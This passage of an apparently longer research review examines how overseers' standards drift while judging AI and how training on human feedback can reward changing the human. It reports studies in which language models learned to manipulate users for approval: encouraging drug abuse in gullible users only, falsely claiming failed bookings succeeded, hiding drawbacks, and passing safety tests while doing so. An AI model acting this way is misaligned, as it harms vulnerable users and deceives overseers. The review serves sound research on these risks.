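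*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses bots in place of people to try to separate what users want to watch from what the algorithm offers them. It concludes that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommendations, if anything, make it more moderate, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. This is good evidence against the popular belief that recommendations push users towards extremism. But it can't show where the preferences came from, and earlier recommendations may have shaped some of them.

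The findings from X and Meta also conflict less than they first appear to. Affective polarisation did not change in either case. On X, people's opinions on particular issues shifted in one direction, which need not push the two parties further apart. Together, the experiments suggest that a few weeks of a new feed can shift loosely held opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and sometimes has no measurable effect. Nobody knows whether such shifts add up over years.

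### From feeds to chat assistants

These experiments cover only the human half of co-drift. A few thousand participants can't noticeably change a ranking system that learns from hundreds of millions of people, so the experiments don't show how the system would change if it were retrained on a population whose views had shifted. They also measured users' political opinions rather than their standards for a good feed, and a user whose opinion of Zelensky has changed may still judge the ranking as she did before.

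The size of the effects may not carry over to chat assistants either. A recommender can only choose among existing posts, whereas an assistant writes a new answer to each question and can respond to objections. Its influence also isn't diluted the way political posts are on Facebook. Someone who asks an assistant whether to confront her landlord gets an answer to that question while she is deciding.

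A ranking algorithm also gives every user a different feed, while one chat model may serve many millions of people. Personalised feeds can pull users in opposite directions, and some of those effects will cancel out across a group of overseers. If a model is slightly too agreeable with everyone, the effects won't cancel out. Overseers who compare their views will still agree with one another, because they have all moved the same way. The contrast isn't absolute. Assistants with memory also adapt to individuals, and X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents.

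The problem with off-switch tests does carry over. Suppose the manager of the imaginary team from earlier worries that the writing assistant has changed its overseers' standards. She takes it away from three of the six for a month, then asks all six to rate some blunt answers. Both groups find them equally rude. The assistant may never have affected anyone's standards, or it may have affected all six and a month without it wasn't enough to undo this, especially as the three were still reading emails their colleagues had written with its help. To tell which, she would need ratings from before the team started using the assistant, or from people who have had little contact with it.

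## How evaluators' standards move while they judge AI output

The manager of the imaginary team needs old ratings to compare with new ones. A public website, Chatbot Arena, collected similar data by accident. For more than a year, its users judged models that had not changed, and their judgments became harsher. An overseer's standard can move like this without the AI persuading her of anything, and seeing other answers may be enough to move it.

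### Harsher votes on unchanged models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site kept adding new models, but many models on it were fixed versions that their developers never updated. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed. They compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates.

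On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and for any given pair the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. Anyone tracking these models by their ratings would have concluded that they were getting worse.

Chen and colleagues set out the possible explanations with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and she accepts an answer only if its quality reaches her threshold r. She votes "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short, that is, when max(q_a, q_b) < r. Such votes can become more common because her threshold rises, or because she reads more closely and notices more flaws, which lowers q_a and q_b. Chen and colleagues call her pickier in either case. But the answers may also have become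 worse for reasons unrelated to her, such as harder prompts or a change in how a company runs the model.

They tested these other explanations one at a time. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. Some models' answers had stayed the same length, which suggests that nobody had altered how those models ran, and for them the share rose by 1.16 points a month. Website redesigns did not explain the rise either.

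Chen and colleagues also tested whether votes on some models could predict votes on others. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If each model had declined for its own reasons, votes on the other models would not have predicted its decline. The test can't rule out harder prompts, though, because they would make every model perform worse at once. The evidence against harder prompts comes from the earlier checks, which relied on labels for language, topic and difficulty because the public data did not include the prompts.

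Individual voters also became harsher: among those who voted over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The site identified voters by network address, though, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people. The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they arrived. Newcomers had presumably picked up their standard elsewhere, perhaps from using other assistants. People were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so a single impressive answer did not seem to matter.

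This fits an old idea in psychology that people judge things against a reference point formed by all the similar things they have experienced. As other AI systems improve, an assistant that stays the same starts to look worse. But Chen and colleagues can't show that better AI caused the change. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over these months, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well.

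Voters' choices between answers were more stable. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. This matters for training because people choose the better answer in the comparisons used in RLHF, but give a thumbs-down when an answer isn't good enough. A thumbs-down from 2024 may therefore reflect a different standard from one given in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the drift on a fixed set of models and correcting for it.

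Comparisons don't fully protect against shifting standards, however. The stable figure is an average over many pairs and could hide shifts in taste that cancel out. Comparisons also wouldn't help the imaginary team, who compared each new version with the previous one rather than the first.

### An improvement that may not have been one

If evaluators became more lenient, the opposite error would occur, and an AI system would appear to improve. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10. Each person rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent human-written paper in their field. Zhang and colleagues then tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match these ratings. The tuned system selected six ideas from the same pool of 100, and the same people rated them,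 typically about three weeks after the first round. They also rated the human idea again, without having been told that they would.

The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher the second time, but the human idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the human idea from their change on the AI ideas. This turned the gain, which an ordinary evaluation would have reported as progress, into a loss of 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

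This is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the researchers' standards may not have moved at all. The correction also relies on one idea per person, and individual ratings were so noisy that a researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her view had changed. The corrected results were compatible with anything from a real gain of 0.45 points to a loss of 0.77.

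People may also have come to like the human idea more because they had seen it before, and an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas were repeats too. When Zhang and colleagues left out the repeated AI ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before correction and 0.12 after. We therefore can't tell whether the tuning worked, and we have reason to doubt it only because the study repeated a human idea.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities when they judged an idea overall, so the researchers' priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores.

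### Criteria that form during grading

Overseers often start without a settled standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term "criteria drift" after watching nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks, then selects the checks that best match the person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The developers graded how well a model had picked out names and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to do this, but they worked out many of them by grading.

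Evaluators sometimes added a criterion because they had seen a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and sometimes reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model tended to do. Two developers started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Grades don't always reveal such changes. One developer twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

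The sessions were short, and the developers' criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the particular answers being judged, and a new model would produce different answers. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. Designers of later tools have accepted that criteria depend on the outputs being judged. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, describes a scoring tool that helps users derive their criteria from the outputs.

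Evaluators who revise their criteria after reading an AI's answer may be learning what the task requires, or may be lowering their standards because the answer is weak. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked experts in nutrition and maths teaching, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for the same tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an answer.

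Some of the new criteria corrected the AI. When an answer about weight loss recommended diets that a nutrition expert considered potentially harmful, the expert added a rule against them. Other criteria copied what the AI had done. After one answer began by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, an expert added that answers should say this right away. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading any answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in maths. The criteria of experts, users and language models also became more alike, often because all three had turned features of the same answer into requirements.

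Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. It is useful to check whether the reason for a new criterion would still hold if another model had written the answers. The reason for the rule against harmful diets would still hold, because it is based on knowledge of nutrition. The relaxed rule about proper nouns seems to be based on how often one model made mistakes, and it would look too lenient with a better model.

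Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write down their criteria before seeing any answers and, if resources allow, come back later to look for problems they hadn't foreseen. This would at least leave a record of what the experts wanted before the AI influenced them. However, the study was small, and the researchers did not test whether writing criteria early leads to better evaluations.

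### When the thing to look for becomes rare

A standard can also move because the mix of cases changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. People who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

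The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared in more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. When people acting as an ethics committee saw fewer unethical research proposals, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

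In another of the experiments, blue dots became more common instead, and people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Both directions matter for AI oversight. Reviewers checking an assistant's answers for flattery may start to flag ordinary politeness if flattery becomes rare. If it slowly becomes common, they may pass remarks they would once have flagged, because they now compare them with worse ones.

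Airport security usually shows the opposite effect. When weapons are rare, people searching X-ray images of bags become less willing to report one, and they miss more. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can determine which effect occurs. They repeated the dot task, telling only some people after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots became rare, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, while people who didn't called more dots blue.

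Lyu and colleagues suggest that people are trying to keep something steady. With feedback, a person sees that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she says "blue" less often. Without it, she can only notice how rarely she has been saying "blue", so she compensates by saying it more. The point at which she says "blue" moves, but her ability to tell the colours apart stays about the same.

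The widening effect is the less reliable of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when such cells were rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. The experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* did find widening in what people count as mental illness, but the effects were small. Widening seems most reliable when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard for recognising it.

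Judging whether an assistant is too deferential often meets these conditions, since nobody can tell the reviewer the right answer. But some overseers will believe that serious failures are very rare, which can make people miss more of them even without feedback. Others will get one-sided feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, points out that an airport screener who stops a bag soon learns whether it held a weapon, but probably never hears about a weapon she let through. An engineer who delays a release over a false alarm will hear about it, while a problem she approves may never be discovered. If she reacts as people do in the feedback experiments, she will raise fewer alarms.

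Such habits can also outlast the situation that created them. In Wolfe's experiment, people sorted images of skin moles and cancers in sets of 80. After a set with feedback and few cancers, they were more reluctant to report cancer in the next set, and the length of the break made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had no clear effect on later ones. A rater who trains on examples with known answers may therefore keep the habits she formed in training when she moves to work that nobody checks.

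### Why changing standards need not mean growing tolerance

Overseers can become more or less tolerant over time, so evidence that their standards have moved doesn't by itself show which way. Arena's voters became less tolerant. But a "both are bad" vote reflects everything a voter cares about, so people could become harder to please about accuracy while getting used to flattery, and their votes would show only the net result.

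When evaluators' standards move with the quality of the AI, their judgments can hide both improvement and decline. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, but across the whole site, people voted "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Their standards had risen roughly as fast as the models had improved. Arena's records cover a period of improvement, so they can't show whether standards would fall as easily if assistants slowly became worse in some respect. If standards did fall that easily, the rate of complaints would again stay about the same.

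## Why training on human feedback can reward changing the human

An assistant trained to earn its users' approval can do so by giving better answers or by making users easier to please. Both raise its score, so lowering users' standards will count as an improvement.

If warm, confident answers make people less demanding, and less demanding people click thumbs-up more often, training will produce more warm, confident answers, even if nobody intends this and the AI has no plan to change people.

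Researchers first identified this problem in recommender systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm changes its own future data. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes. But they warned that the problem could arise wherever training uses human feedback.

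Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. In one of their tests, a wrong guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. Ordinary training did not teach the system to exploit this, because it corrected each guess only for its own error. When they trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the behaviour often spread, although the scoring had not changed. A company that tries out several versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the highest approval would be using a roughly similar selection process.

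*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed all the users' tastes towards the same point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. Ordinary engagement figures don't reveal this, because a user can stay engaged even after the system has completely overwritten her tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared how much a user liked each item with how much she would have liked it if her tastes had developed without the recommender. A large gap suggests that the recommender has changed her to suit its content.

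In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested an algorithm that chose 30 political articles in sequence for each simulated user. The algorithm first worked out which way the user leaned, then showed left-wing users a run of right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This hardened their views and made them more likely to click later left-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built this reaction into the simulated users, so the result is evidence about what the algorithm can discover, but little evidence about how real people react.

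### A reward that depends on the person's state of mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the argument into a general mathematical form, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that learns from reward. At each step t the world is in a state sₜ, the system takes an action aₜ, the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the system earns a reward R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Because the reward function R stays the same, this description cannot represent a person who changes her mind about what is good.

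A dynamic-reward Markov decision process makes room for her. It has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. Each cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the AI's action. Because aₜ can affect θₜ₊₁, the AI can influence the person.
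- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that the person would give this step if she were in cognitive state θ.

The developer still has to decide which θ to score with. One option is to score each step by the person's state at the time, which makes the total reward the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from t = 0 to t = H − 1. Training a recommender on clicks over a long period in effect does this, since each click depends on the user's state at that moment.

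Suppose an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's current state | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI always shows him conspiracy theories, it receives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. If it always does nothing, it receives 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories yields 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, while doing nothing yields 20, 30 and 100. Influencing Bob therefore yields more reward than doing nothing over any horizon longer than two steps, although he objects to it at the start.

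The same logic applies whenever influencing a person lowers the AI's reward once but raises it from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If she gives higher rewards on average after the change than the AI could get without changing her, influencing her is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should arguably be lower than −100, to reflect all the years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new outlook, and each would keep escalating his scores without end to outweigh the other's. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

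We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started, she is glad it did. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count and find problems with all of them.

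### Scoring by the person's original preferences

A developer could score every step with the original Bob's reward function, R_θ₀. The influenced Bob's enthusiasm would then add nothing to the AI's reward. Each conspiracy theory would reduce that reward by 100, so the AI's best policy would be to leave him alone.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. The policy that gets the most reward is then to keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovered, the AI would get more reward by making him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his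 preferences later might not help, because by then he may ask for the same encouragement.

Even an AI that serves a person's original preferences can change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet. He will hate that life once he is living it, and will no longer want it.

Chat assistants usually learn from people who rate an answer after reading it, so if the answer flatters or misleads them, they rate it under its influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to having someone score everything that came before using the views they hold at the end. In their example, if Bob scores the first conspiracy theory after becoming a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100, so influencing him is rewarded even over a single step. A reward model trained on ratings like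 these may learn which answers win people over.

### What a shorter horizon can fix

Another remedy is to have the system plan only a step or two ahead. During training, it then can't carry out manipulation that takes longer than that, and influence like Bob's doesn't have time to increase the system's reward.

But a short horizon can also hide harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes the user's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

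OpenAI faced a similar choice after the GPT-4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it would also increase the reward for influence they never regret, as with Bob, who is perfectly satisfied after being influenced.

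It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system has learned to plan. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner meant to maximize only its immediate reward played a game against its own past choices. Some learning algorithms still learned to give up immediate reward for more later. Even a system that does maximize only immediate reward can change people by accident, as the next-choice recommender did in the 2022 simulation.

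Developers could instead limit the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences would develop under the AI system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. It would limit the gap to δ_max at any one step and to a total budget B over the whole period. This allows gradual change but not sudden or very large change, and it works only if the baseline is right. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate life without a recommender. A chat assistant has no obvious equivalent, and nobody knows what its daily users would want now if they had never used one.

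### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to manipulate people for approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played users and rated their conversations with it. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations rated especially good or bad.

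There were four kinds of conversation, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them, often within a few rounds:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip.
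- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that most were sensible and only some still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who isn't vulnerable could therefore talk to such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong.

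The obvious defences worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with another language model helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

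These experiments show that the incentive can take effect quickly if users respond in the right way. Williams and colleagues designed those responses, and they acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic. Much of what the model learned was also simpler than changing people. The therapy and politics users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the model only had to supply it. The booking and advice conversations are closer to Bob's case because the model earned better ratings in them by changing what users believed or did.

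El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. In marketing, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive claims. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

Models can exploit real users' feedback too, sometimes in harmless ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chat models trained to earn "love" reactions. People tended to give these reactions as they were leaving, so the models learned to end conversations. This took advantage of an existing habit without changing the users. In the most heavily trained model, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. The model sometimes answered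 several messages in a row with "Bye!"

### Signs of influence in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, instill value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. It calls this disempowerment potential because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what she does afterwards. Language models classified the conversations, and over 95% of the labels checked were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

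Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

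To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Training on these ratings might therefore reward harms that users don't notice, even if it discourages those they do.

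The ratings can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. People may also have liked these conversations for other reasons, though the pattern held across topics.

The problem also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. One would expect this if training were rewarding influence, but there are other possible explanations, and Sharma and colleagues do not settle on one. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase was spread over several months. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about those, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the rated conversations. A shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase, because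 the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

### Whether deployed models act on the incentive

The thumbs-up data suggest that the incentive Krueger and colleagues describe is present in real feedback. It is less clear whether training passes it on. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of answers. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. The reward model neither amplified the problem, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have done, nor corrected it.

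The GPT-4o update, which made users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks part of the reward, is the clearest case of a released model that learned to please. But the model could have earned good ratings from people whose standards had not changed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it gained approval by making users easier to please, and users had the update for only a few days.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a stricter test, in which a recommender exploits its influence if it behaves differently from one that went through the same training in a world where its actions couldn't affect users' later preferences. Researchers can switch that effect off and compare the two in a simulation, but not with real people. None of these studies makes an equivalent comparison for a released assistant.

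Accidental influence can move an overseer's standard just as far as influence that training selects for, but it could make her stricter or more lenient, and training harder on approval need not strengthen it. Influence that training selects for should make her easier to please, and it should grow as training gets better at finding whatever earns approval. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please between 2023 and 2024. If the incentive to make them easier to please was already affecting them, something else outweighed it, at least in their overall votes.

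## What happens when models retrain on people they have influenced

An assistant may make its users fonder of warm answers. If the developer then trains the next version on those users' latest ratings, that version may be warmer still and strengthen their preference further. The process may also settle, either near what users would have wanted without the assistant's influence or somewhere else. Nobody has followed a released assistant and its users through this feedback loop for long enough to learn which happens. Researchers have instead analyzed simplified loops mathematically, run simulations and looked for signs of the loop in chat logs. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about people.

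### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Other economists replied in 1954 that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it.

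Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The usual theory of machine learning assumes data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. For an assistant, those data would include ratings from people who have been using it.

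Retraining then means finding the model that makes the smallest errors on the data the last model gave rise to:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here z is one example, and the loss ℓ measures the model's error on it. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is tested on the data it would bring about.

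Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their example, and the same numbers could describe two school classes. Without a forecast, 70% of pupils in one class would pass an exam and 30% in the other. The school publishes a predicted pass rate for each class, and for every four points a prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate moves one point in the same direction. The stable prediction for the stronger class is 76.7%, because 76.7% of its pupils pass once that prediction is published. For the weaker class it is 23.3%, which also comes true, although publishing it lowered the pass rate from 30%.

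The school could get a better score by exaggerating its forecast. If it predicted a 90% pass rate for the stronger class, only 80% would pass, but each pupil's result would be less uncertain, and the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, which fits the model to people as they are. Plain retraining is only learning, since it takes the latest data as given, but it still influenced the pupils as a side effect.

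Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. For retraining to converge on the stable model, the model's influence on people must be small relative to the curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to at most about a thousandth of what it was.

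If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. It can also fail to settle when people's response to predictions jumps. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the model's prediction then switches between 1 and 0, forever. Farina and Perdomo give a real example of a jump in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

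*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the threshold, even finding a stable model becomes as hard as a family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by using many models. If a developer keeps every model that a suitable learning algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture becomes stable no matter how strongly people respond to the predictions.

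### Why a stable model can look right

Stability means only that the data people now produce give the developer no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they already think. Users who have grown to like a warm assistant will likewise keep rating it highly. To learn whether a blunter assistant would have served them better, the developer would need ratings from people who had used one over time, and those ratings don't exist.

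A system's existing users may be a particularly poor guide to its accuracy in the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect an app's existing users, its potential users or both. In the worst case for learning, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate when tested on existing users. This is a limiting case in a proof, and nobody has observed it in chat assistants.

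### A signal that survives retraining

The most hopeful result comes from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), which considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The prediction affects watch time, because the platform displays videos with longer predicted watch times more prominently. But viewers also respond to things the platform doesn't control, such as the video's quality. Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of people's responses that doesn't depend on the deployed model.

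Write s for a video's quality and fₜ for the platform's current prediction. The average watch time is then

a·s + b·fₜ

where a is the strength of people's response to quality and b is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. The platform retrains by choosing the new prediction f that minimises the average of

(f − Y)² + d·f²

where Y is the observed watch time and d sets a penalty on large predictions. The minimum lies where the slope is zero, so 2(f − a·s − b·fₜ) + 2d·f = 0. Solving for f gives the update:

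fₜ₊₁ = (a·s + b·fₜ) / (1 + d)

The prediction stops changing when it reaches a·s/(1 + d − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by b/(1 + d), so the prediction converges if b is positive and less than 1 + d.

Suppose a platform has a good video with quality 1 and a poor video with quality 0. It initially predicts 0 for the good video and 1 for the poor one. The table shows what retraining does when a = 0.2.

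| | b = 0.7, d = 0 | b = 1.1, d = 0 | b = 1.1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good video after 5 rounds | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| Poor video after 5 rounds | 0.17 | 1.61 | 0.21 |
| First round with the good video ahead | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Good video in the long run | 0.67 | grows without limit | 0.5 |
| Poor video in the long run | 0 | grows without limit | 0 |

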